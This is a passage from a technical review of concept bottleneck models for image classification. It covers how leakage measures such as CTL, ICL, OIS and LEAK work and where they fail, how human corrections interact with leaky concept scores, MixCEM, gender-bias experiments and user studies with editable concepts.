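Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, used such maps to build a benchmark. They drew a box 90 pixels wide around the peak of each concept's map and counted how often it contained the named part. For ordinary bottleneck models built on eight image networks, the rate ranged from 11.7% to 26.2%. If the images were 224 pixels wide, as is usual for these networks, the box would cover about 16% of each image, so many of these rates are not far from what a randomly placed box would achieve. In one photograph, the score for "gray forehead" fell only from 86.4% to 82.7% when the researchers removed the head.

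Huang and colleagues then built a model that compares local image features with learned examples of bird parts, and added training losses that keep its maps aligned with the picture. With the ResNet-18 network, the rate rose from 22.6% to 62.8% and label accuracy from 77.2% to 78.6%. In the audit, by contrast, limiting scores to local evidence lowered accuracy a great deal. The two results may be compatible, because an accurate map does not guarantee local evidence. Saralajew and colleagues note that features deep in a network need not match the same position in the picture, so a feature located at the wing can contain information from the head. Still, Huang and colleagues found that removing the named part lowered concept accuracy more in their full model than in a version without the extra losses, which suggests that some of the improvement is real.

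Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, used masking instead of maps. They blacked out bird parts and measured the average change in concept scores. In an ordinary bottleneck model, scores changed by 0.113 when the mask covered the relevant part and by 0.107 when it covered an unrelated one. In a concept embedding model, the changes were 0.035 and 0.034. For one bird, the predicted tail color stayed the same after the mask covered its tail. The researchers suggest that the models infer the tail from the chest or other parts. On photographs of everyday scenes, where concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons, the ordinary model showed a clearer but still modest difference, with changes of 0.144 for relevant masks and 0.095 for unrelated ones.

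The same researchers found that a network's depth mattered more than its receptive field, which again seems to conflict with the audit. They trained networks on pictures of triangles and squares whose positions and shapes were unrelated, then searched for the change outside a shape's region that would most alter its concept score. Scores were easier to alter in networks with seven layers than in networks with three or four, even when the receptive field stayed the same. This search allows changes that would never occur in a real picture, so it measures how vulnerable a score is, while the audit measures how much species information scores contain on ordinary photographs. Depth also did not have the same effect in simpler, fully connected networks.

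### Data that tie concepts to the right place

In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) tested whether better concept annotations would solve the problem without any change to the model. They generated several versions of a dataset, each with 10,000 pictures of three playing cards. The concepts were the individual cards, such as "four of clubs", and the label was the poker hand. Every annotated card was visible in the picture.

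When the cards varied freely or came from many different hands, most concepts had 70% to 80% of their positive relevance on the correct card. For a network trained without concept labels, the share was 30% to 40%, close to the one-third expected by chance.

In another version, each type of hand always contained the same three cards, much as each bird species in CUB has one list of concepts. The concepts were visible and perfectly annotated, and concept accuracy was 99.99%, but the model predicted most concepts from the wrong cards. The two and four of hearts, for example, appeared only in the straight flush and always together, so the model could not learn from the data which was which. It did correctly locate the four of clubs and the four of spades, which each appeared in two different hands.

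The results for chest x-rays were less clear. With separate annotations for each x-ray, the maps for different findings highlighted different areas, but even the best-located findings had just under 40% of their relevance inside the areas radiologists had outlined. When Furby and colleagues kept only x-rays with one fixed combination of findings per class, the maps for all findings looked alike. The fixed combinations may not be the only reason, because these restricted datasets were also much smaller, at between 636 and about 45,000 x-rays compared with more than 220,000.

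Raman and colleagues obtained similar results by varying how many concept combinations a model met in training. They measured how much a concept's score could differ between two real pictures with the same true value for that concept. Training on more combinations made the scores more consistent in artificial pictures, everyday scenes and CUB. As researchers normally use CUB, there is little room to add combinations, because the majority vote leaves only one per species, or 200 in all.

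## How leakage is measured and what the measures miss

The probes in the bird audit measure how much information about species a model's concept scores contain, but faithful scores would contain some of it too. Leakage measures therefore subtract what the true concepts reveal about the label. Some measures do this for all the scores together, and others for one or two scores at a time.

### Information in the whole bottleneck

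*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* defines leakage as a conditional mutual information,

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where ĉ is the full list of concept scores. The last term is the uncertainty about the label that remains once both the true concepts and the scores are known. Zero means that the scores add nothing about the label to what the true concepts already reveal.

In the majority example, the leaky code stores the unannotated concept c₃ in the decimals of the score for c₁. The true values of c₁ and c₂ leave 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the label. The scores remove all of it, so the leakage is 0.5 bits.

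The definition cannot detect leakage when the true concepts determine the label, because H(y | c) is then zero and the measured leakage is zero whatever the scores contain. With CUB's per-species annotations, for example, an extractor could encode the species in the decimals of a single score and still have a measured leakage of zero.

### Information in single scores and pairs

Parisini and colleagues compare each score with its own concept. Their concept–task leakage score (CTL) for concept i is

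CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

Their interconcept leakage score (ICL) for concepts i and j is

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

A CTL of zero means that a score carries no more information about the label than its true concept does. An ICL of zero means that two scores share no more information, relative to their entropies, than the two true concepts do. Negative differences count as zero because they indicate a poorly learned concept. A model's overall CTL is the average over its concepts, and its overall ICL is the average over pairs of concepts.

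In the majority example, the true value of c₁ matches the label three times out of four and carries 0.19 bits of information about it. The leaky score reveals both c₁ and c₃, which determine the label when they agree, so it carries 0.5 bits. Its CTL is the difference, 0.31. The score for c₂ is faithful and has a CTL of zero, so the average CTL is 0.16. The ICL is zero because neither score contains information about the other.

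The average of 0.16 is well below the 0.5 bits that the whole bottleneck leaks, partly because c₃ adds 0.5 bits for a predictor given both c₁ and c₂ but only 0.31 bits for one given c₁ alone. Averaging then halves the 0.31. With more concepts, averaging can hide almost all of the leakage. No CTL can exceed 1, so a single concept score that fully revealed the species would raise the average over CUB's 112 concepts by less than 0.01, although the leak would still show in the values for individual concepts.

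CTL also measures only how much information a score carries about the label, regardless of which concept that information comes from. Suppose the unit named c₁ outputs the value of c₃ instead. Since c₃ predicts the label exactly as well as c₁, the CTL is zero, even though the score doesn't track c₁. Concept accuracy would reveal the problem, because the score would match c₁ only half the time.

### Scores that rely on trained classifiers

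Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed two earlier measures in 2023. For their oracle impurity score (OIS), as Parisini and colleagues describe it, one trains small networks to predict each true concept from each concept score and records their AUCs in a matrix π(ĉ, c). A second matrix, π(c, c), holds the AUCs for predicting the concepts from one another's true values. Then

OIS = (2/k) ‖π(ĉ, c) − π(c, c)‖,

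where k is the number of concepts and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Zero means that each score predicts every concept exactly as well as the true concept would. The label does not appear in the formula, so OIS can detect leakage about the label only if it also concerns an annotated concept. In the majority example it is zero, because there are no annotations of c₃ to train a network on.

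The second measure, the niche impurity score, is the AUC for predicting a concept from a group of other concepts' scores. It can detect information that no single score contains. A value of 0.5 means the group predicts the concept no better than chance.

Debole, Barbiero and colleagues proposed a measure that does involve the label. Earlier tests, such as Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment with absent digits, checked whether scores for irrelevant concepts could predict the label, which requires knowing which concepts are irrelevant. Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, instead rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, starting with the weakest. For each ℓ from 1 to k, they train one linear classifier on the scores of the first ℓ concepts and another on the true values.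 They compare the two by F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive examples found:

gap(ℓ) = F1 from scores − F1 from true values

LEAK = Σ max(gap(ℓ), 0) / (kZ)

Z is 1 minus the average F1 obtained from the true values, so LEAK cannot exceed 1. LEAK is zero when the scores never give a higher F1 than the true values.

In the majority example, either leaky score alone gives an F1 of 0.75, the same as its true concept, because no cutoff on the score is right more than 75% of the time. With both concepts, the true values give 0.75 if the classifier uses c₁ whenever the two disagree, while the leaky scores can give 1. The gaps between leaky and true F1 are therefore 0 for one concept and 0.25 for both, Z is 0.25, and LEAK is 0.25/(2 × 0.25) = 0.5. In practice, a penalty on large weights could keep the classifier from learning to use this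 leak.

Debole and colleagues tested LEAK on simulated scores. LEAK was at most about 0.02 for random scores and for true concepts with added noise, and reached 0.96 for scores that mostly encoded the label. When they mixed the concepts together, LEAK was between 0.58 and 0.60 whether the mixture made up a quarter of each score or all of it, so it detected the entanglement but did not measure its severity.

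### A leak that single scores and pairs cannot reveal

Most of these measures fail on an invented variation of the majority example. Let r be a yes-or-no feature of the input that is true half the time and unrelated to the concepts, such as whether the light comes from the left. The decimals of the first score now encode r, and those of the second encode whether r and c₃ differ (their exclusive-or).

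Neither score alone gives any information about c₃. If the second score shows that r and c₃ differ, c₃ is still equally likely to be true or false, because r is unknown. The two scores together reveal c₃, and therefore the label. The table compares this split leak with the original one, assuming all the probabilities are known exactly.

| Measure | Faithful scores | Original leak | Split leak |
|---|---|---|---|
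| I(y; ĉ \| c), in bits | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| CTL, average | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| ICL, average | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OIS | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LEAK | 0 | 0.5 | at most 0.28 |

LEAK can register part of the split leak because a linear classifier can get three of the four combinations of r and c₃ right. A label predictor with a hidden layer could use the whole leak.

Gradient descent may rarely find such a neat code, since each half is useless without the other. But a bottleneck with a hundred scores can spread information across them in many ways, and measures that examine one or two scores at a time will miss information that appears only when more are combined. Measuring the whole bottleneck together avoids this problem but doesn't show which concepts are responsible.

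### Estimating information from continuous scores

On real data nobody knows the probabilities, so researchers estimate these quantities from samples. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* does this with two classifiers. One predicts the label from the true concepts, and the other predicts it from both the true concepts and the scores. Each classifier's average loss on test examples estimates the corresponding entropy, and the difference between the two losses is the estimated leakage.

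The worse a classifier is, the further its expected loss lies above the true entropy. Suppose the true entropies are 0.50 and 0.48, so the true leakage is 0.02. If the first classifier's loss is 0.50 but the second, which has more inputs to learn from, has a loss of 0.53, the estimated leakage is −0.03, even though true leakage cannot be negative. If the first classifier is the worse one, the estimate is too high. Overconfidence adds to these errors, so the researchers rescale each classifier's logits to make its confidence match its accuracy.

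Tests of the estimator used simulated data with 50 or 200 concepts and 500 or 2,500 input features. Some features determined the true concepts, while others leaked into the scores. The estimate fell in nearly every setting as the number of leaking features was reduced. It did so most consistently with XGBoost, which builds a sequence of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. A small neural network also worked reasonably well when there was little noise. A few estimates were negative, all in the smallest setting. These tests show that the estimate usually moves in the right direction, which is easier than getting the number of bits right.

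Parisini and colleagues use a nearest-neighbor method instead. For each example, it finds the three others most similar on both variables, then counts how many examples are at least as close on each variable separately. Lower counts mean the variables share more information. The method needs enough data for the neighbors to be close, and they rarely are in high dimensions.

In these experiments, concept embedding models represented each concept with 16 numbers. The estimator's bias depends on the number of dimensions, so subtracting an estimate for a yes-or-no concept from one for a 16-number vector would give a meaningless result. Parisini and colleagues therefore leave out the subtraction and average I(vector; y)/H(y) over the concepts. That average can rank similar models, but it counts the information that a faithful representation would contain along with any leakage.

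Parisini and colleagues also define a measure for models that keep two vectors per concept, one for "present" and one for "absent". Training sometimes uses the true concept value to select the matching vector. The model can then learn to put more label information into the matching vector than into the other, which they call alignment leakage. They measure it by subtracting the label information in the non-matching vectors from that in the matching ones. The difference was clearly above zero on CUB and on their version of the majority data, but not on three other datasets.

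The ICL formula has a weakness even for single numbers, because it uses entropy and a continuous score has no entropy in the ordinary sense. The usual substitute, differential entropy, can be negative. For scores spread evenly over an interval 0.01 wide, it is about −6.6 bits. Converting probabilities to logits also changes differential entropy but not mutual information. The same leak could therefore produce different ICL values depending on how one estimates the entropies.

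### How well the scores predict a model's behavior

To test CTL, ICL and OIS, Parisini and colleagues replaced all of a model's concept scores with true values. They then subtracted the model's resulting accuracy from that of a label predictor trained on true concepts. A large difference means the model's label predictor relied on something the true concepts lack. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with this difference across models. The two image datasets of simple shapes and the majority data each come in two versions, one with weakly related concepts and one with strongly related concepts.

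| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority data, weakly related | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Majority data, strongly related | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Flat shapes, weakly related | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Flat shapes, strongly related | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3D shapes, weakly related | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3D shapes, strongly related | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CUB | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
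| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

The researchers write that both of their scores systematically outperform OIS, but ICL does so on only five of the eight datasets, while CTL does so on all eight. CTL accounts for between 24% and 71% of the variation between models, based on the squared correlations. The models differed widely in λ, the weight on the concept loss. A very low λ increases leakage and makes replacement more harmful, so even a crude measure could do fairly well here.

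Comparing similar models was a harder test of the measures. Two models trained on the 3D shapes, with λ at 0.1 and 0.01, both had 100% concept accuracy and 100% label accuracy. After replacement, the model with λ at 0.1 was as accurate as a predictor trained on true concepts, while the other was 67 percentage points less accurate. CTL and ICL identified the leakier model in this pair and in two others. OIS varied too much between repeated evaluations to do so.

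OIS was also well above zero for independently trained models with hard scores. It was about as high for them as for some models that leaked heavily. One likely reason is that the formula squares each difference, so errors in the AUCs add up instead of canceling out. If every estimate is off by 0.05, OIS is 0.1 even when the scores are pure. The niche impurity score was high for the hard models too, and tended to be lower in the leakier model of each pair.

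CTL and ICL were close to zero for the hard models, which suggests that the errors of these particular models revealed little about the label. This result was not guaranteed, because hard scores can leak through their errors. In the majority example, a hard score that missed c₁ whenever c₃ was absent would have a CTL of 0.12. Parisini and colleagues nevertheless treat near-zero values for hard models as a basic requirement, on the grounds that hard models cannot leak by definition.

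Replacing predicted concepts with their true values is also an imperfect test for leakage. Parisini and colleagues regard a loss of accuracy after replacement as proof of leakage, but they do not regard good performance as proof of its absence. Concept embedding models can perform well after replacement despite severe leakage.

### Models trained on machine-made annotations

Debole and colleagues used LEAK and other measures to test what happens when vision-language models replace human annotators. They compared an ordinary bottleneck model trained on human annotations with four models whose annotations came from machines. One used yes-or-no answers from LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. LaBo and the label-free model used CLIP's similarity scores, and VLG-CBM used the object detector Grounding DINO. All five had the same list of concepts for each dataset.

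The quality of the machine annotations varied greatly. On CUB, 97% of the concepts Grounding DINO reported were correct on average, and it found 90% of the concepts present. On computer-generated pictures of colored shapes, no annotator averaged more than 32% correct among the concepts it reported, possibly because such pictures differ from the photographs the annotators learned from.

The table also includes a disentanglement score. The researchers train a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict the true concepts from the concept scores, then measure how much each concept score contributes to predicting each concept. If Pᵢⱼ is the share of concept score i's contribution that goes to concept j, its disentanglement is 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ logₖ Pᵢⱼ. This is 1 when a concept score helps predict only one concept, even if that is the wrong one, and 0 when it helps predict all of them equally.

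| Dataset | Model | Label F1 | Concept AUC | LEAK | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored shapes | Human annotations | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| | LLaVA answers | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| | LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| | Label-free | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Celebrity faces | Human annotations | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
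| | LLaVA answers | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| | LaBo | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| | Label-free | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| CUB | Human annotations | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| | LLaVA answers | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| | LaBo | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| | Label-free | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

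Many of the concept AUCs are far below 0.5, which would ordinarily mean that the scores rank examples backward. The researchers may have calculated them differently, so the values are best used only to compare models.

High label accuracy doesn't require good concepts. On the celebrity faces, where the label is the person's gender, the label-free model predicted the label almost perfectly even though its concepts were much worse than those of the model trained on human annotations. The model trained on human annotations also leaked, mostly through a few concepts such as "big lips" and "bald".

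On CUB, the model trained on human annotations has the highest LEAK, and two of the models with the worst concepts have the lowest. LaBo's value of 0.01 mainly reflects how little information its scores contain about the species. Debole and colleagues warn that models with poor label accuracy will get low values for this reason. CUB's annotations also determine the species, so when all 112 concepts are included, a model's scores can't predict it better than the true values do. A low LEAK is therefore weak evidence of faithful concepts unless the model also predicts the concepts well.

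Debole and colleagues state in their abstract that concept accuracy and concept quality are not strongly correlated. Their results support this for leakage but not for the other measures. Across 75 trained models, the rank correlation of concept AUC was 0.86 with disentanglement and −0.76 with OIS, so models with more accurate concepts also tended to have purer ones. (They print a different formula for OIS, so their values are not comparable with those of Parisini and colleagues.) LEAK was unrelated to disentanglement and OIS, but its correlation with label F1 was 0.64 overall and 0.97 on CUB. Part of this correlation is expected, because both LEAK and label F1 increase when the scores predict the label better. The 75 models are also five near-identical training runs of each of 15 combinations of model and dataset, so they provide less evidence than 75 independent models would.

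### Information that a model contains and information it uses

None of these measures shows whether the label predictor uses the leaked information. Experiments that control both the concepts and the rule for the label can help determine this. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for such experiments because existing datasets rarely allow this control. Of the 123 papers on concept bottleneck models it reviews, 72 used CUB. The benchmark's main task is to sort pictures of cartoon robots into two types by features such as head or foot shape.

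To test for reliance on leakage, researchers rounded a model's concept scores to 0 or 1 and fed them to its label predictor. Rounding changes none of the model's yes-or-no answers, so a model that relied only on those answers would lose no accuracy. When CLIP had labeled the concepts, or when CLIP or a language model had chosen them, rounding reduced accuracy about as much as replacing the scores with the true values did. The researchers concluded that these models relied on leaked information. But rounding also removes legitimate uncertainty and gives the label predictor inputs that may not have appeared in its training data, so these effects may explain some of the loss.

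In another test from the benchmark, models contained information they could hardly use. The researchers trained concept embedding models on robots with six kinds of feet and tested them on robots with ten. The label depends on whether the feet are pointed or flat, but the concept list covered only the original six kinds. A probe trained on robots with the four new kinds recovered their foot shape from the concept vectors with 99% accuracy, while a probe trained on the original kinds reached only 30% to 90% on the new ones. The vectors therefore contained the missing concept, but in a form that a label predictor trained on the original robots could not reliably use. A measure based on mutual information would still count this information.

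The reverse problem arises when the label does not come from the concept scores. The benchmark includes an energy-based concept bottleneck model that scores the concepts from an internal encoding of the picture and predicts the label from the same encoding until someone corrects a concept. Its concept scores could be perfectly faithful, with a CTL and ICL of zero, and still play no part in the prediction. When CLIP labeled the concepts, this model was 83.8% accurate. Correcting at most one concept per robot reduced its accuracy to 66.2%, presumably because the correction made the prediction depend on the concepts.

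## What happens when a person corrects a leaky concept

Correcting a concept replaces its score with a fixed value, which erases anything else the score contained. In the leaky code for the majority example, the decimals of the score for c₁ encode the unrecorded concept c₃, so correcting c₁ erases the information about c₃. The label predictor for this code gives a positive label when s₁ + 0.94s₂ − 0.97 is above zero.

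In one example, only c₁ is present. The scores are 0.95 and 0.01, the result is −0.011, and the model correctly predicts a negative label. A person then confirms that c₁ is present, which sets s₁ to 1. The result rises to +0.039 and the predicted label becomes positive, which is wrong even though the person and the original score were both right about c₁.

The table shows the four cases in which c₁ and c₂ disagree.

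| c₁ | c₂ | c₃ | Result before | Result after setting s₁ to the true c₁ | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.029 | −0.039 | negative |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.011 | −0.039 | positive |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.011 | +0.039 | negative |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.029 | +0.039 | positive |

Two of the eight equally likely inputs now get the wrong label, so accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. Setting both concepts to their true values also gives 75%. Correcting only c₂ leaves accuracy at 100%, because its score contains only c₂.

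Faithful scores allow at most 75% accuracy, so the corrected model has lost only the leaked information. But it doesn't become less confident. When c₁ and c₂ differ, a predictor trained on the true values would give each label a probability of one half. In these cases the leaky model, with its rule multiplied by 500 as before, gives one label a probability above 99.999% and is wrong half the time.

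Choosing a more typical replacement value doesn't help, and accuracy is again 75%. The label predictor treats the 95th percentile of s₁ (0.99) as "c₁ present and c₃ true" and the 5th percentile (0.01) as "c₁ absent and c₃ false".

Corrections can still help when the extractor makes mistakes. Suppose c₁ and c₂ are present, c₃ is absent, and the extractor wrongly scores c₁ at 0.01. The model then wrongly predicts a negative label, and correcting c₁ makes the prediction positive. The effect of corrections therefore depends on how many mistakes they fix and how much useful information they erase. In simulated corrections on CUB, most of the replaced scores were already on the right side of 0.5, since the extractors got only about 3% of concepts wrong.

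### Corrections to x-ray and bird models

Koh and colleagues replaced the predicted values of the ten x-ray concepts with the true values one at a time, starting with the concepts whose replacement had most improved predictions on held-out data. Replacing two concepts lowered the error in the arthritis grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model was slightly worse than the sequential and joint models before any correction, but it had the lowest error once all ten concepts were corrected. Its label predictor had trained on true values, so it had not learned to use any other information in the scores. Unlike the other models, the joint model with λ = 0.01 had slightly higher error after correction.

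For the bird models, the researchers replaced groups of related concepts in random order. The gain was large only after they had replaced several groups. The independent model benefited more than the sequential one, and the joint model, which had been the most accurate of the three before correction, did not improve.

Leakage could explain the joint model's failure, but there are other possible causes. Its label predictor used logits, and Koh and colleagues suspect that the percentile values they used were partly responsible. A label predictor trained on predicted scores may also handle true values badly simply because few of its training inputs were that clean. The joint model that used probabilities responded better to corrections, but this doesn't show that leakage was the cause, because probabilities make leaks harder to use, remove the need for percentiles and are closer to the true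 values of 0 and 1.

The simulated person was also unusually reliable. The researchers took every bird correction from the species list, assuming that experts make no mistakes and that all birds of a species share the same attributes. If a body part was out of view, they set its concepts to "absent", which could give the label predictor a combination of attributes that no species has.

Parisini and colleagues provide stronger evidence that leakage is involved, because the leakage they measured correlated with the accuracy lost after correction. For example, they compared two models of flat shapes. Both used logits and had 99% concept accuracy and 96.5% label accuracy. When all the concepts were replaced with their true values, the model trained with λ = 5 matched a predictor trained on true concepts, while the model trained with λ = 0.5 fell 14 percentage points short.

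They suggest using each concept's leakage score to estimate the risk of correcting that concept. This works for the original majority code, where the concept score for c₁ leaks and the one for c₂ does not. It fails for the split leak, where neither concept score appears to leak on its own, yet overwriting either one erases c₃.

In the cancer example, the model's tumor grade score also contains information that the cancer has spread. A clinician who corrects the grade erases that information, so the recommended treatment may change for reasons unrelated to the grade. She can't tell from the screen that this has happened.

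### Leaked information that survives a correction

In a concept embedding model, leaked information can remain after a correction. The model computes two vectors from the input for each concept, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent", and passes a mixture of them to the label predictor:

ĉ = p̂c⁺ + (1 − p̂)c⁻,

where p̂ is the predicted probability that the concept is present. A person who marks the concept as present sets p̂ to 1, so the label predictor receives c⁺. But the extractor computed c⁺ from this particular photograph, and the vector can still contain information about the species that has nothing to do with the concept.

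This helps on ordinary photographs, because correcting a concept doesn't erase useful information that the concept list lacks. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) added random black and white specks to test images, so that they differed from the training images, and then corrected the concepts. Once every concept was corrected, an ordinary bottleneck model was equally accurate on clean and noisy images, because all its scores had been replaced with constants. The concept embedding model was still much less accurate on noisy images, because the noise had distorted its vectors and the corrections could not repair them. The researchers call this leakage poisoning, and they also found it in models with side channels.

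They propose that a corrected model should be at least as accurate as the best classifier that uses only the corrected concepts. For a set S of corrected concepts with values c_S, they write this minimum as E[P(y | c_S)], the average probability of the correct label given those values. When both concepts are corrected, the leaky majority model's accuracy is 75%, which is exactly the minimum. A model can therefore meet this standard even if it leaks and corrections lower its accuracy.

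Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues built a model called MixCEM that reduces its use of leaked information when it is unsure of a concept. Each vector consists of a fixed part, the same for every image, and a part r(x) computed from the image:

c⁺ = fixed part + (1 − H(p̂))r(x),

where H(p̂) is the entropy of the predicted probability in bits. The vector for "absent" has the same form. At p̂ = 0.99, the model keeps 92% of the image-specific part; at 0.9 it keeps 53%, and at 0.5 it keeps none. Training also drops some of the image-specific parts at random and rewards the fixed parts for predicting the label from true concepts, so the label predictor learns to manage without the leak.

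On clean CUB images with a quarter of the concepts available, MixCEM and the concept embedding model both reached about 74% accuracy before any correction, compared with 56% for an ordinary bottleneck model. When noise affected 5% of the pixels, accuracy fell to 30% for MixCEM and 24% for the concept embedding model. MixCEM's main advantage came after corrections. On noisy animal photographs with a tenth of the usual concepts, its reported improvement over the concept embedding model was up to about 48%.

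MixCEM still fell below the minimum standard on CIFAR-10, and briefly on a dataset of celebrity faces. The researchers attribute both failures to unreliable concept labels. The method also depends on the model becoming less certain when an image is unusual, which may not happen if the image contains a familiar but misleading cue. If noise makes a concept unreadable to the expert too, the expert cannot correct it.

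Koh and colleagues also tested the models with misleading backgrounds. They cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. An ordinary network got 62.7% of the species wrong. The joint and independent bottleneck models each got 48.2% wrong, and the sequential model 49.6%. Many species share each concept, so the concepts appeared against many backgrounds in training and were less closely tied to any one of them. The joint model did no better than the independent one here, although it was about four percentage points better on normal photographs. Part of its usual advantage may come from cues that disappear when the background changes, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

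One version of the same test used an incomplete concept list. After all the available concepts were set to their true values, MixCEM was over 10 points more accurate than IntCEM, a concept embedding model trained specifically to respond to corrections.

### Explanations that hide the real reason

A linear label predictor is supposed to be easy to interpret because each weight shows how much a concept contributes to the label. In the leaky majority rule, c₃ decides the label in half of all cases. But the weights are 1 for c₁ and 0.94 for c₂, so a reader would conclude that only those two concepts matter, and about equally.

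Explanations of single predictions are no better. When c₁ is present and c₂ is absent, the model displays scores of 0.95 for c₁ and 0.01 for c₂ if c₃ is false, and 0.99 and 0.01 if c₃ is true. The two explanations look almost the same, yet the labels are opposite. A reader would probably take 0.95 and 0.99 as slightly different degrees of confidence in c₁.

Leakage can also make a concept seem more important than it is, as with c₁ in the three-concept model of Mahinpei and colleagues and a weakly informative concept in one of the single-concept x-ray models. Odd weights can also arise without leakage. If black wings and black tails nearly always occur together, a label predictor can divide the weight between them in many ways without changing its predictions. Such a correlation can't explain the majority result, because those concepts were independent.

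When a model uses hundreds of concepts, the ones a person reads may not be enough to produce its prediction. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (Tong, Salaun and colleagues, 2026) describes a photograph that the model correctly labeled "frying". The largest contributions came from sensible concepts such as "a stove", "a kitchen" and "an oven". But 332 concepts contributed to the prediction, and when the researchers kept only the top 25, the label changed to "cooking". The other 307 contributions were each small, but together they were about as large as the top eight.

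### Gender bias

Tong and colleagues studied whether concept bottleneck models can reduce gender bias, because a model that has to describe a scene using concepts such as stoves and footballs should have less access to the appearance of the person in it. They used 20,792 photographs of people performing 200 activities. Men and women appeared about equally often overall, but within each activity the more common gender made up 61.5% of the photographs on average.

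Their measure, bias amplification, is how accurately one can guess a person's gender from the model's predicted activity, minus how accurately one can guess it from the true activity labels with enough random errors added to match the model's accuracy. A positive value means the model's mistakes are more strongly related to gender than random mistakes would be.

All the models in the table use CLIP. The ordinary classifier is a single layer trained on CLIP's image embeddings. The bottleneck models use concepts written by a language model, and the top-k version keeps only the k highest concept scores for each image and sets the rest to zero. Adversarial training adds a second network trained to predict gender from the model's output, and penalizes the model when the prediction is correct.

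| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification | Accuracy with adversarial training | Bias amplification with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 30.74% | 7.12% | – | – |
| Ordinary classifier | 44.10% | 8.68% | 42.83% | 7.21% |
| Concept bottleneck | 41.51% | 8.19% | 40.06% | 6.87% |
| Concept bottleneck, top-k | 43.35% | 7.84% | 42.69% | 6.29% |

The ordinary bottleneck lowered bias amplification by only half a percentage point, which is not surprising because a linear bottleneck with enough text concepts can copy a biased classifier as easily as any other classifier. The top-k filter lowered bias by another 0.35 points and raised accuracy. The researchers report a 28% total reduction, from 8.68% to 6.29%, but most of it came from adversarial training, which helped the ordinary classifier almost as much.

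They also tried removing concepts associated with gender, which they identified from the largest weights of a bottleneck model trained to predict gender. These concepts included "a necktie" and "a blouse", but also "clay" and "a mat". In a second approach, they had a language model rate the concepts and removed the 46 it rated most biased. Retraining without the biased concepts didn't reduce bias, and the researchers suspect that the model learned to get gender information from the remaining scores. Setting the biased concepts to zero without retraining reduced bias by only 0.3 to 0.5 points and lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points. A model may therefore still use gender information after a person removes the concepts that name it.

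### What people do with concepts they can change

The simulations replace concepts automatically, but a person has to notice a mistake and decide to correct it. Bogani and colleagues observed how people do this in their two decision-support studies, one on fraudulent emails and one on sparrows. They randomly assigned participants to receive no help, the label alone, fixed concepts, or concepts they could change. Each participant classified ten items without feedback.

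Neither study varied leakage. With independent training, the label predictor could not learn to use leaked information, so the results do not show how people would fare with a leaky model.

In the email study, 363 participants judged messages using six concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". Accuracy was 76% without help, 81% with the model's label, and 83% with either fixed or editable concepts. When the model was wrong, participants who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. Changing concepts brought no clear benefit. Participants were right on 82% of the emails where they changed a concept and 83% of those where they didn't.

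The 342 participants in the sparrow study benefited more from changing concepts. They were right on 88% of the pictures where they changed at least one concept, compared with 79% of the others. They may have chosen to change concepts on pictures they found easier to judge, so the changes may not account for the whole difference.

People corrected far fewer mistakes than the simulations assume. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of the concepts the model had wrong and 5% of those it had right. In the email study, they changed 22% and 9%. In both studies, about a third of the people who could change concepts never did, and the rest rated the model lower than the label-only group did on one of eight trust questions, about whether it could outperform a novice. Bogani and colleagues suggest that seeing wrong concepts may reduce trust, although overall trust did not differ significantly between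 the groups.

The way people enter corrections may matter too. Bogani and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Furby and colleagues in which lay participants used sliders to change yes-or-no concepts in a blackjack task. The study found some evidence that changing concepts helps, especially when the model is less accurate, but it had only 13 people in each condition. Sliders would be particularly confusing with a leaky model. In the majority example, moving the slider for c₁ from 0.95 to 0.98 when c₂ is absent would look like a small increase in confidence but would reverse the label.

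## What it costs to keep concepts faithful

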